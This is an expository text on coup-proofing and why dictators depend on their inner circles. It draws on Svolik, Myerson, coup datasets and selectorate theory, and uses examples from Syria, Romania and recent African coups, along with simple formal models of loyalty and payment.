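# Coup-proofing and dictators' dependence on their inner circle

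## Why no dictator rules alone

A dictator needs soldiers, police, officials and informers to carry out his orders, and these people are in a better position than anyone else to remove him. A coup occurs when people inside a regime force out its ruler. Measures a ruler takes to prevent one are called coup-proofing. For example, he may set one armed force to watch another, or put relatives in the important military commands. To judge such measures, we need to know why a ruler needs his subordinates and what he can and cannot promise them.

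*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik 2012) begins with Bashar al-Assad, who became president of Syria on July 17, 2000. His father, Hafez al-Assad, had ruled since 1970 and had groomed Bashar's elder brother Basil to succeed him. When Basil died in a car accident in 1994, Bashar had trained as an eye doctor and was living in London. Hafez called him home and hurried him through the army. Bashar became a captain in 1994, a major a year later, a lieutenant colonel in 1996 and a colonel in January 2000 (Bronson, *Syria*, 2000). Hafez died that June. The same day, the authorities lowered the minimum age for a president from 40 to 34, Bashar's age, and within hours Vice President Abdelhalim Khaddam had put him at the head of the armed forces. A month later, Bashar won 97.27 percent of the vote in a yes-or-no referendum in which he was the only candidate (Human Rights Watch, *World Report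 2001*, 2001).

Assad could learn little from that figure about whose cooperation he would need the next morning. Bronson, writing the same autumn, named those people. Ali Aslan, the chief of staff, controlled the army. Mustafa Tlas was the long-serving defence minister. Assef Shawkat, Assad's brother-in-law, held one of the main security posts, and Ghazi Kanaan ran Syrian military intelligence in Lebanon, where Syria kept 22,000 troops. The so-called Alawi Barons, the power brokers of the religious minority that dominated the regime, operated behind the scenes. Without these people, Assad, an eye doctor by training, would have had a title but no real power.

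Hafez al-Assad spent six years removing men who might threaten his son Bashar's succession. He dismissed the commander of the air force, the head of the Republican Guard, the chief of military intelligence and Hikmat Shihabi, who had been chief of staff for 24 years. He also removed Ali Haydar, who had led the special forces, after Haydar told him that Bashar lacked the experience to rule. *Does Bashar al-Assad Rule Syria*, a 2003 article, reports that Syrian taxi drivers, when asked why it had to be Bashar, answered that there wasn't anyone else. After these dismissals, the air force and the Guard still needed commanders, and each new commander received the same power that had made his predecessor a threat.

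The old guard could also push back. Days before Hafez died, Shihabi escaped a corruption inquiry by leaving through Lebanon, and Khaddam was among the dignitaries who saw him off. Even so, the Barons had a strong reason to accept Hafez's son Bashar, who ruled until 2024. They needed a ruler they could agree on about as much as he needed them. They remembered the 1950s and 1960s, when Syria had one coup after another, and knew, as Bronson puts it, that only by "hanging together" would they keep their position.

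### The dependence argument

Like Assad, rulers generally depend on others, because ruling a country takes force, administration, money and information. People have to guard the border, break up demonstrations, run the courts, pay the teachers, and collect the taxes or sell the oil that pays for it all. Information is the easiest need to overlook, but a ruler must find out what his subjects want, who is plotting, and whether officials have done what they report. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorship, Egorov and Sonin (2026) call the ability to gather and process information a major prerequisite both for governing well and for the dictator's own survival.

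No dictator, however gifted or ruthless, can guard every building or read every report in a country himself. He has to delegate, which gives other people real power. An officer who can order a battalion to clear a square can also order it to stay in its barracks or seize the palace.

Hafez al-Assad took power from a leader who depended on him, and later faced a similar threat from his own brother. In 1970 he was defence minister and head of the air force under Salah Jadid, then Syria's leader. When Jadid sent troops into Jordan, Hafez withheld air cover and the troops had to retreat. The episode exposed Jadid's weakness and allowed Hafez to take his place. In the winter of 1983–84, Hafez was in hospital with a heart condition and had left a small committee of trusted associates in charge. His brother Rifat, who commanded an armed organisation that Hafez had built up to balance the regular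 army, moved troops and heavy weapons into Damascus with his allies. Hafez recovered in time to regain control, and banished Rifat to Paris.

A ruler therefore stays in power only while enough of the people who work for him continue to do so. The idea is old. Aristotle, in a passage that Svolik uses as the epigraph to his introduction, warned that oligarchs risk falling out both with the people and among themselves. In the 1550s Étienne de la Boétie, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, described four or five men who keep the tyrant in place, six hundred who profit under them, and six thousand under those. He added that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards. Nearly two centuries later David Hume, in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, wrote that a despot might drive his harmless subjects like beasts but must lead his own guards "like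 men, by their opinion", because one man's physical strength is limited.

A ruler needs enough people to serve him, but he does not necessarily need any particular one of them. He can replace a general who refuses an order if other officers will arrest the man and one of them will take his job. Subordinates are dangerous when they act together, and some rulers have made that almost impossible. Svolik counts Stalin after his purges, Saddam Hussein and Fidel Castro among the rulers whose allies could no longer credibly threaten them. These men still governed through police chiefs, generals and party secretaries, but they had destroyed their subordinates' ability to join forces.

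Every way of keeping subordinates' cooperation also has a drawback. Egorov and Sonin write, for example, that money spent on loyalists is not available for the police and secret service, and that a competent subordinate is more likely to betray the ruler.

### Coups, uprisings and purges

An autocracy is a state whose people have no regular opportunity to replace the government by voting. Its leader is called the ruler, dictator or autocrat. His inner circle consists of the officials, officers, party figures and relatives who have direct access to him and a share in power. "Inner circle" is an everyday term, less precise than the "winning coalition" of selectorate theory, which means the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power.

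Svolik defines a coup as the forced removal of a ruler by any regime insider, military or civilian. This is broader than the everyday sense of a military takeover, and broader than the definition used in some datasets, which count only attempts in which soldiers take part. It includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964. By this definition, coups removed more than two-thirds of the dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In a self-coup, by contrast, a sitting ruler stays in office and seizes extra powers, for instance by closing the legislature. In a purge, the ruler removes a member of his inner circle by dismissal, arrest, exile or killing.

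In a popular uprising, people outside the regime force the ruler out by mass action. Svolik's example is Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania. In December 1989 Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in the town of Timişoara, and the crowd of about 100,000 began demanding his resignation. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed, he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. But protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and after a summary military trial soldiers shot him and his wife. The uprising the crowd began succeeded because the soldiers refused to keep suppressing it, so a ruler depends on his own men in an uprising as well.

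Khrushchev's fall in 1964 left the Communist Party in charge of the Soviet Union, whereas Romania's communist regime fell with Ceauşescu. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes three outcomes when an autocrat loses power. Someone from the same leadership group may replace him, in which case the regime survives. Democratically elected leaders may take over. Or a different group may oust the old one and set up a new autocracy, which happens in about half of all regime changes. A member of the inner circle can hope to keep his post under a new ruler from the same group, but he has much less to hope for from a new regime.

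### Control, power-sharing and the missing referee

Svolik distinguishes two conflicts in a dictatorship. The conflict between the rulers and the excluded majority they must hold down is the problem of authoritarian control, and the conflict between the dictator and the allies with whom he governs is the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Assad inherited the power-sharing problem on his first day in office. The problem of control became acute in March 2011, when protests broke out in the southern city of Deraa and spread across Syria within two weeks. His government had already frozen electricity prices and raised heating-oil subsidies and public salaries, hoping to keep the public calm. By late April, its forces were firing live rounds at demonstrators.

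Guarding against a revolt can make a coup more likely. A ruler who faces a large and organised opposition may have only the army to turn to, and the weapons and organisation that let soldiers crush a revolt also let them depose him. Soldiers who know that he depends on them demand more in return. Svolik mentions the Egyptian military, which came to control a complex of commercial enterprises, and the Uruguayan military, which in 1973 secured a formal place in government through a National Security Council.

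Svolik gives the same two reasons why both problems are hard. Dictatorships have no independent authority with the power to enforce agreements among the dictator, his allies and the men who do the repressing, and any dispute can ultimately be settled by violence. A minister in a democracy whose prime minister cheats him can go to a court, his party or the voters, and everyone expects the result to stand. A general cheated by a dictator has no such recourse, because courts that answer to the ruler will not rule against him, and even if they did, somebody with troops would have to enforce the judgment. The possibility of force therefore shapes the bargaining even in quiet years, because each side considers what the other could do. In Svolik's account, the allies' only effective deterrent against a dictator who takes more than his agreed share is the threat to replace him.

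### The commitment problem

Suppose a leader wants the throne and a captain has troops who could win it for him. Myerson (2008) models this relationship in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, and invented numbers can illustrate the difficulty. The throne is worth 10, and the leader promises the captain 3 of it. They have an even chance of winning, and the captain loses 1 by fighting, whatever the outcome.

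If the captain believes the promise, he expects half of 3, minus his cost of 1, which leaves him 0.5 ahead. The leader expects half of the remaining 7, or 3.5. Both do better than if they stayed at home. But after the victory, the captain has already done his part, and nobody can stop the leader from keeping all 10. The captain foresees this, expects to lose 1 by fighting, and refuses. The leader therefore loses his expected gain of 3.5 because he is free to break his word. An honest leader would do no better unless the captain could tell he was honest.

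This is a commitment problem: people do not believe a promise because nobody can enforce it once keeping it stops paying.

Matters improve if the leader will need the captain again. In Myerson's model new challengers keep arriving at random, the ruler has to defeat each of them, and a captain who has not received his pay stays at home the next time. The captain will fight only if his yearly income *y* satisfies

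*y* ≥ *c*(δ + λ) / *p*

where *c* is his cost of fighting, *p* the chance of winning, λ the average number of challengers per year, and δ the yearly rate at which both men discount later income. Let the throne bring in 2.5 a year, let a challenger appear every five years on average (λ = 0.2), and let δ be 5 percent. The captain then fights for anything from 0.5 a year upward. Say the leader has promised him 0.75. (These are the same 10 and 3 as before, spread over the time until the next challenger.) A ruler who keeps paying can expect his reign to be worth about 11.7 to him. A ruler who stops paying pockets the full 2.5 a year, but he has no one to fight for him and falls to the next challenger, so his reign is worth only 10. He pays.

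If a challenger comes once in fifty years and everything else stays the same, paying the captain is worth about 29 to the ruler and cheating him is worth about 36, so the ruler stops paying.

A ruler keeps his promise to a supporter only as long as he expects to need him. He has less reason to keep it when he feels secure or can easily find a replacement. Myerson points out that a leader who could replace any captain without losing anything would have no incentive to pay any of them.

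The captain also has a commitment problem. He may swear never to turn his troops on the ruler, but he still commands them, and he would get 2.5 a year as ruler, compared with 0.75 as captain. A ruler who doubts the oath has reason to dismiss him before he can attempt a coup, so a captain who suspects he is about to lose his command has reason to act first, even if he had not planned to.

Egorov and Sonin caution that a game between a dictator and one subordinate is a tool for studying institutions and networks, and that it describes an actual dictatorship no better than a game between an employer and one employee describes a firm. A real ruler has many subordinates, and how safely he can cheat one of them depends on whether the others find out and how they respond.

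## How dictators lose power: insiders, crowds and foreign armies

Dictators have lost power to their colleagues, as Khrushchev did, far more often than to a crowd, as Ceauşescu did. Svolik listed every authoritarian leader, excluding interim leaders, who held office for at least a day and lost it by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could clearly establish how 303 of the 316 leaders lost power.

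| How the ruler lost power | Number | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more than three times as many rulers as the public forced or pressed out of office. Even if insiders had no part in any of the 13 unclear cases, their share would still be 65 percent.

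### What the figure counts

The 68 percent is insiders' share of non-constitutional exits. Svolik excludes natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and votes by a ruling body to focus on cases where the ruler most plausibly left against his will. Using the same data, McGovern (2016) found in *Dictators Who Dominate* that about two-thirds of all dictators left by non-constitutional means. Insiders therefore removed roughly 45 percent of all dictators (68 percent of two-thirds).

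The figure is lower in other datasets. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, followed 773 people who took control of a non-democratic government between 1950 and 2016 and kept it for at least a week. Of the 709 exits they classify, 386 were resignations, either voluntary or because of failing health, and 53 were natural deaths in office. Coups removed 149 leaders, or 21 percent, and protests removed 31, or 4 percent. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, cite another dataset, in which coups account for a third of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012 and non-violent mass protests for 7 percent. The share of dictators who fall to a coup therefore ranges from about a fifth to almost half across the three datasets, but in all three there are five or six coups for every successful uprising.

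Part of the disagreement comes from resignations. Erich Honecker, the East German leader, cited poor health when he stepped down in October 1989. But, as Croissant and colleagues recount, other members of the communist elite had pressed him to quit because they feared that his hard line against the protests would bring them all down. Sudduth and Bell accept a ruler's health as the reason unless there is very strong evidence of a plot. That rule is sensible for classifying hundreds of cases, but it will hide some insider removals.

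The datasets also use different definitions of an insider. Svolik, who counts civilians as well as soldiers, puts Khrushchev's fall in the same category as the officers' coup against Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966. Sudduth and Bell separate reshuffling coups, in which a new person takes charge of the existing regime, from regime-changing coups, in which the new leader immediately and significantly alters the political institutions. They class regime-changing coups as challenges from outside the ruling coalition. Of their 270 forced exits, insiders were responsible for 38 percent if we count only reshuffling coups and legal manoeuvres such as impeachment, and 62 percent, close to Svolik's figure, if we add regime-changing coups.

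Svolik's broad definition is better for working out whom a ruler depends on. A colonel who overthrows a king and abolishes the monarchy may never have belonged to the court, but he uses troops that the king paid and had to trust. Some assassins were also on the ruler's payroll. The Islamic extremists who killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981 reached him as soldiers in his own military parade.

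The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne keep a widely used list of coups. They count illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat a head of government. Unlike Svolik's definition, theirs excludes quiet removals under legal cover but includes failed attempts and coups against elected governments. Index on Censorship reports that they found 13 attempts in Africa from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful, and one of the failures took place in São Tomé and Príncipe, a democracy.

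Geddes and colleagues instead count regime breakdowns. They identify 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and record a breakdown only when there is a change in the basic rules about who belongs to the leadership group. A coup in which officers of one ethnic group overthrow a junta dominated by another therefore counts, even though soldiers rule before and after. By this measure, only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. In military dictatorships, the leader had a 16 to 20 percent chance of losing office in any given year, while the regime had about a 13 percent chance of breaking down. In monarchies, the figures were about 5 and 2 percent.

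Former allies decide a fallen dictator's fate if the regime survives, and his enemies usually do if it collapses. Geddes and colleagues studied what happened to leaders who fell together with their regimes. Where a new autocracy followed, 14 percent died, 22 percent went to jail, 38 percent went into exile and only about a quarter were unharmed. Where democracy followed, 60 percent were unharmed. Rulers who had concentrated power in their own hands fared worst, so such rulers have little reason to leave quietly. Counting every loss of office, whether or not the regime survived, 69 percent of them faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent of leaders in regimes run by a dominant party.

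Very short reigns inflate the number of coups somewhat. McGovern calculates that the median dictator in Svolik's data lasted three and a half years, or six if we exclude those who lasted less than a year. But when Svolik counted only leaders who had held office for at least a year, coups were still by far the most common way to lose power.

### Why insiders have the advantage

A list of fallen rulers leaves out the people who tried and failed to remove one, so it can't be used to compare the odds of success. Of the 13 African coup attempts that Powell and Thyne counted, eight succeeded, which is a high rate. Crowds also do well once they are large enough. Croissant and colleagues examined 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful protests grew too large for the police to control and the ruler needed the army to survive. In 31 of them, the ruler lost power within a year. Crowds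 have more difficulty getting that many people into the street in the first place.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that a coup takes a handful of people, while a revolt takes tens of thousands. Insiders know where the ruler sleeps, which units guard him and who resents him, and some of them command troops. A few people who meet at work every day can also sound each other out in private, although a single informer among them can get them all killed. Kotkin (2026) writes in *The Weakness of the Strongmen* that the security services "at once ensure regime survival and pose the greatest threat to it."

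Ordinary citizens may hate the ruler just as much and still stay at home. One more person in a crowd of 50,000 barely affects the outcome, but he can go to prison for being there. He would be safer if everyone came, and he can't know whether they will. Suppose 1,000 people all want the ruler gone. One will march alone, another will join once he sees one person marching, a third once he sees two, and so on, until all 1,000 are in the street. If the second person instead waits to see two marchers, the first marches alone and the police take him away. Nobody else joins, although the other 998 people are as angry as before.

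Dictators try to keep people ignorant of one another's views. Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist quoted by Sudduth and Bell, explains that East German opinion polls showed a dramatic fall in support for the regime from the late 1970s onward, but only senior officials could read them. The inner circle therefore knew how weak the government was, while citizens did not. Ceauşescu made the mistake of calling his rally in Bucharest, where everyone in the crowd could hear the others.

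A ruler's show of strength also deters outsiders better than members of his own coalition. Sudduth and Bell compared rulers who took power by overthrowing the previous regime with rulers who emerged from a reshuffle or crisis inside it. The first group were three to five times less likely to lose power by force. They had already shown that their supporters would take risks for them, which deterred rebels, protesters and officers who wanted to replace the whole regime. The effect faded over time. Overthrowing the previous regime also gave rulers no measurable protection against reshuffling coups and impeachments, because the people who carry these out belong to the coalition whose strength is supposed to deter them.

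### When the crowd and the army act together

Many rulers fall to a crowd and to their own soldiers at once. Croissant and colleagues sorted their 40 cases by what the army first did. In 19 it used large-scale force against the protesters. In 15 it refused to use such force or openly sided with the crowd (a loyalty shift). In the other six, officers staged a coup. The ruler was out within a year in all six coups, 13 of the 15 loyalty shifts and 12 of the 19 cases of large-scale force. In those 12, the most common cause was pressure from inside the regime. For example, after the Polish army and police shot striking shipyard workers in 1970, the party leader Władysław Gomułka kept control of the streets, but members of the Politburo soon pushed him out.

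Svolik codes Romania in 1989 as a popular uprising, while Croissant and colleagues code it as a loyalty shift. The labels are compatible because the first describes who started the process and the second describes what the army did. In Tunisia in January 2011, weeks of protest drove out Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, who had come to power in 1987 by removing his predecessor. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz list him among the rulers unseated by protests. Croissant and colleagues agree that the protests came first, but they write that the army induced him to accept exile in Saudi Arabia, after soldiers had climbed out of their armoured vehicles to pose for pictures with demonstrators.

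Sources disagree on how to classify the fall of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. Enormous protests broke out against him in early 2011, and in February the generals pressed him to quit and took power as the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count this as a revolt, while Croissant and colleagues count it as a coup. *Tackling democratic subversions is the pathway to preventing coups in Africa*, from the South African research institute ISS Africa, lists it as an uprising. It also lists Burkina Faso in 2014, which Croissant and colleagues code as a coup, and Zimbabwe in 2017, where the army put Robert Mugabe under house arrest before the large demonstrations against him began.

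President Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar fell in a similar way in October 2025, but ISS Africa counts his fall as a coup. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* describes how, after weeks of protests led by young people, an elite army unit called CAPSAT ousted him and installed one of its own, Colonel Michael Randrianirina. The same unit had helped Rajoelina to power in 2009. It is hard to justify calling Rajoelina's fall a coup and Mubarak's an uprising, since in both countries protesters created the crisis and officers ended it by taking over.

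Mubarak would probably have stayed in office without the crowd, and he might well have stayed if the generals had been willing to shoot. When both the protest and the army's refusal to shoot were necessary, a dataset that records one cause per ruler leaves one out. If we counted all 62 of Svolik's uprisings and democratic resignations as removals by insiders, on the grounds that someone in uniform must have stood aside, the insiders' share would rise from 68 to 88 percent. Recording one cause can also understate the role of crowds, because some of the 205 coups surely followed protests that made the ruler look likely to fall. Croissant and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the crowd and the army separately. Their results suggest that protest gives the ruler's men a reason to reconsider their support, and that he usually falls if they do.

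### Coups since the Cold War

Svolik's totals cover six decades, and how autocrats typically lost power changed over that time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended his data to 2012 and looked at all the ways autocrats left office, including elections and natural deaths. They define a coup more narrowly than Svolik, as an illegal seizure of power by the military. Such coups removed about half of the autocrats who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10 percent in the decade before 2012. The share who fell to revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 percent, and reached a quarter from 2010 to 2012.

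Kendall-Taylor and Frantz offer several reasons why coups now topple fewer dictators and popular revolts topple more. Military regimes, which routinely change leaders by coup, fell from 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to less than 10 percent by 2014. In Argentina's military dictatorship of 1966–73, for example, coups toppled two of the three leaders. Western governments also began to suspend aid after coups against elected governments, which made seizing power less rewarding, although the United States partly resumed military aid to Egypt within a year of the 2013 coup there. Social media made it easier for people to see that others shared their anger, though Kendall-Taylor and Frantz add that autocrats can use the same tools to track opponents.

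The long decline in coups is well supported, but the surge in revolts is less certain because it rests on three years dominated by the Arab uprisings and on the decision to count Mubarak's fall as a revolt. Whether a dictator falls to a coup or a revolt matters in practice, since democracy followed 45 percent of the revolts that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted and only 10 percent of the successful coups.

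Coups then became more common again. According to NoonPost, which draws on Powell and Thyne's data, the world averaged one successful coup a year in the decade before 2021. In 2021 there were five, four in Africa and one in Myanmar. From 2020 to the end of 2025, soldiers carried out eleven successful coups in nine African countries: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Chad, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. These brought the number of successful coups in Africa since 1950 to 111, according to *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026).

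Some entries on this list are doubtful. In Chad, President Idriss Déby died in 2021 of wounds from fighting rebels, and officers then installed his son, so nobody in the regime removed the old ruler. In Guinea-Bissau, soldiers deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló in November 2025, just after an election that both he and his main opponent claimed to have won. The Council on Foreign Relations calls it a "ceremonial coup", and Embaló's critics suspected that he had arranged the takeover himself to stop the vote count. Failed coups are even harder to count. *Coup Contagion?* calls the December 2025 attempt in Benin the fifth failed coup in Africa since 2020, but Powell and Thyne had already found five by the end of 2023, and NoonPost reports seven.

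The new coups weaken the idea that coups were dying out, but they do not directly refute Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, because several of the leaders they overthrew were not autocrats. Mohamed Bazoum, whom Niger's soldiers overthrew in 2023, was an elected president. Testing the trend would require the share of all autocrats since 2012 who fell to coups, which cannot be calculated from a list of coups alone. The new coups may also lead to more coups. If coups declined partly because there were fewer military regimes, each new junta adds a government of the kind that most often loses its leader to a coup. In Mali and Burkina Faso, the second coups removed leaders whom the first had brought to power. On August 29, 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's junta across the capital, Niamey, for several hours before the government regained control, as allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning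 to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes. It was the most serious challenge General Abdourahamane Tchiani had faced since taking power in 2023.

Crowds have also played a part in this wave of coups. Yekple and Mitkov observe that people often came out to cheer the soldiers, and argue that the crowds wanted the generals to remove bad leaders and then return to barracks. Plotters who expect such a welcome have less reason to fear public resistance.

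### Foreign armies

Foreign powers remove few dictators. Svolik counts 16 such cases, and Sudduth and Bell count 24 since 1950. Their 24 include Imre Nagy of Hungary, whom the Soviet Union overthrew in 1956, and Jean-Bédel Bokassa of the Central African Republic, whom France overthrew in 1979. A ruler's supporters offer little protection against foreign intervention, because the intervening states usually have far stronger forces than he does.

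Once a ruler has broken his inner circle, most of the remaining threats come from outside it, such as uprisings and foreign armies. Svolik notes that, in the cases he describes, no dictator who had become too strong for his allies to threaten fell to them. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke. Bashar al-Assad survived the 2011 protests by having his army fire on the protesters, but rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Svolik's table has no separate row for rebels, but Sudduth and Bell count 28 rulers who lost power to a rebellion.

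In January 2026 a US raid removed Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, but left most of the people who had governed with him in place. An invasion like that of Iraq in 2003, by contrast, destroys the regime along with its leader. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, thinks Maduro's removal might allow regime insiders to gain some independence and influence, though he says it is too early to be sure. If he is right, Maduro's subordinates got much of what a coup could have given them without the risk of attempting one.

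Foreign troops can also keep a ruler in power. Regional partners helped Benin's presidential guard put down a coup attempt in December 2025, according to allAfrica's *How Africa Can Halt the 'New Wave' of Coups* (2025). Russian forces intervened during a mutiny in Niamey the following August, and Tchiani's junta survived, ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports. Foreign soldiers make attractive guards because they have no obvious claim to power themselves. But they take orders from another government, so a ruler who needs them to survive a mutiny has to keep that government satisfied as well.

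## Selectorate theory: who must be paid, and how much

Most rulers have to buy the cooperation they depend on, and selectorate theory is an attempt to calculate how much they must pay. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which describes every government, democratic or not, by two numbers: how many people have some say in choosing the leader, and how many of those people the leader needs.

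### The selectorate and the winning coalition

The selectorate, or *S*, is everyone with some formal or practical chance of belonging to the group that keeps a ruler in power. According to the book's definition, quoted in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2013), members have the characteristics that a country's institutions require for choosing its leaders and that are necessary for receiving the private benefits that leaders hand out. Depending on the country, these characteristics may be noble birth, military rank, party membership, wealth, sex or age.

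The winning coalition, or *W*, is a part of the selectorate large enough that its support gives the ruler power over everyone else, including people with no say in who rules. It is narrower than the inner circle, which may include a brother or an old friend whose support the ruler does not need. If he needs ten generals and pays twelve, he wastes the money he pays the extra two.

| System | Selectorate (*S*) | Winning coalition (*W*) | *W/S* |
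|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | Small: the royal family and aristocracy | Small: the leading princes and nobles | Fairly high |
| Military junta | Small: senior officers | Small: the most important commanders | Fairly high |
| One-party state | Large: party members, or all voters if the party stages elections | Small: top party, police and army officials | Very low |
| Presidential democracy | All adults | Half of them | 1/2 |
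| Parliamentary democracy of the British type | All adults | Half the voters in half the districts | 1/4 |

The two democratic fractions come from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. In the theory, a junta differs from a one-party state mainly in how many people could replace a supporter. Few officers are senior enough to join a junta, but a party leader may have millions of members to choose from.

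### How a ruler keeps his coalition

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) models politics as an endlessly repeated game with four steps in each round.

1. The ruler picks a coalition and divides the round's revenue. Some of it buys public goods, such as safety or the rule of law, which benefit everyone. Some buys private goods, such as cash, monopolies or licences to take bribes, which only his coalition receives. He keeps the rest.
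2. A challenger picks a coalition of his own and offers a different division of the same revenue.
3. The members of the selectorate choose between the two men. The ruler falls if fewer than *W* members of his coalition stay with him and at least *W* people back the challenger.
4. The winner pays what he offered, and the next round begins with a new challenger.

The ruler pays exactly as many supporters as he needs, so losing one is enough to bring him down. The challenger therefore tries to tempt at least one away, and he can offer the entire revenue because he gets nothing if he loses.

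But he can offer it only once. The model assumes that every leader likes some members of the selectorate better than others, for reasons such as friendship, kinship or ideology. A leader who has just taken power fills his coalition with the people he likes best, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. A defector who helped him win therefore has the same chance of a lasting place as anyone else, which is *W/S* if there are *W* places and *S* candidates. Because of the commitment problem, the challenger cannot credibly promise the defector more.

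The sitting ruler's supporters know he has already chosen them as favourites and expect him to keep paying them as long as he rules. This gives him an advantage over any challenger, called the loyalty norm. When *W/S* is small, a new ruler would probably leave them out, so they tend to stay loyal even if they neither like the current ruler nor feel any duty to him.

### The price of a supporter

A simplified version of the game, with invented numbers, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the ruler hands out only private goods, and a supporter who gets twice as much money is twice as well off. Revenue is *R* per round and each supporter receives *z*. The discount factor *d* is the value now of one unit of income next round, so with *d* = 0.9 a supporter values 10 next round as much as 9 now.

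A supporter who stays receives *z* in every round, which is worth *z*/(1 − *d*) to him. If he defects, he gets an equal share of the whole revenue once, and after that he has a *W/S* chance of receiving *z* in each round. He stays if

*z*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *R*/*W* + [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × (*W*/*S*) × *z*

The ruler pays no more than he must, so his total bill is

*Wz* = (1 − *d*)*R* / (1 − *dW*/*S*)

Let revenue be 100, the discount factor 0.9 and the winning coalition ten people.

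| Selectorate (*S*) | Each supporter gets | Total bill | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 40 | 60 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 18 | 82 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 11 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 10 | 90 |

When *S* is 10, the ruler needs everyone eligible. Any successor would too, so a supporter can change sides without risking his place. The ruler therefore has to match the challenger's offer in full, which leaves him with nothing.

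When *S* is 20, a supporter who defects collects 10 at once, but then has only an even chance of a place. That chance of later income is worth about 8, so defecting is worth about 18 in total. Staying is worth about the same over time, because he now receives 1.8 in each round. He therefore has no reason to leave, although the ruler keeps more than four-fifths of the money.

Most of the saving comes from the first few replacements. Adding two spare candidates to a selectorate of ten cuts the bill from 100 to 40, while adding 900 to a selectorate of 100 saves less than one. No number of replacements can bring the bill below (1 − *d*)*R*, which is 10 here, because a challenger can always offer the whole treasury for one round. If supporters cared much less about the future and *d* were 0.5, the minimum would be 50.

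How much the ruler can save also depends on how secure he seems. A ruler who has just taken power has not yet chosen his permanent coalition, so his backers are no surer of a place under him than under the next challenger. In the example, he has to pay out the full 100 in his first round, whatever the size of the selectorate. An ailing ruler also has to pay more, because his supporters can count on much less future income from him. If *S* is very large and they give him only an even chance of surviving from each round to the next, the amount he must pay rises from 10 to 55. Hafez al-Assad therefore had good reason to worry about how his illness looked to his generals.

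In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the popular version of the theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith advise rulers to keep the coalition small and the selectorate large. *Selectorate Theory* (2014), a summary of both books, explains that a large selectorate lets a ruler replace troublemakers. The argument is slightly different in the formal game, where supporters stay because they fear what the next ruler would do, and the sitting ruler never threatens to dismiss anyone.

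### Why a large coalition favours public goods

Real governments also build roads and courts, and the size of the coalition affects how much they spend on them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, enough to provide a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. With a coalition of ten, she can instead give each supporter $100, which they prefer. With a coalition of 100, she could give each only $10, so they would rather have the public good. At a coalition of 50, the cash and the public good are worth the same to each supporter. The number of people outside the coalition doesn't affect her choice. In a country of a million people, the public good would be worth $20 million in total, but a leader who needed only ten supporters would still give them the cash.

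Most policies combine the two kinds of goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates, who described how many African governments made farmers sell their crops to a state board at a fixed low price. The governments then offered cheap loans, fertiliser, seed and irrigation to keep farmers producing. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but officials could give the subsidies to their supporters and refuse them to others. Armies also provide both kinds of goods, and where the coalition is small, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect overpriced contracts for cronies and luxuries for officers to matter more than fighting ability.

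Public goods also weaken the loyalty norm. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, give the general condition for a ruler's survival. In it, *g* is the amount of public goods, *v* and *u* are the values that a supporter puts on public and private goods, and the hats mark the challenger's best offer:

*v*(*g*) + *u*(*z*) + [*d*/(1 − *d*)](1 − *W*/*S*)*u*(*z*) ≥ *v*(*ĝ*) + *u*(*ẑ*)

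The long expression on the left is the ruler's advantage, the value of the private goods that a defector stands to lose. It excludes public goods such as roads and courts, because a defector will enjoy them under either the ruler or the challenger. A ruler who wins support mainly by providing public goods therefore has less to take away from supporters who leave him.

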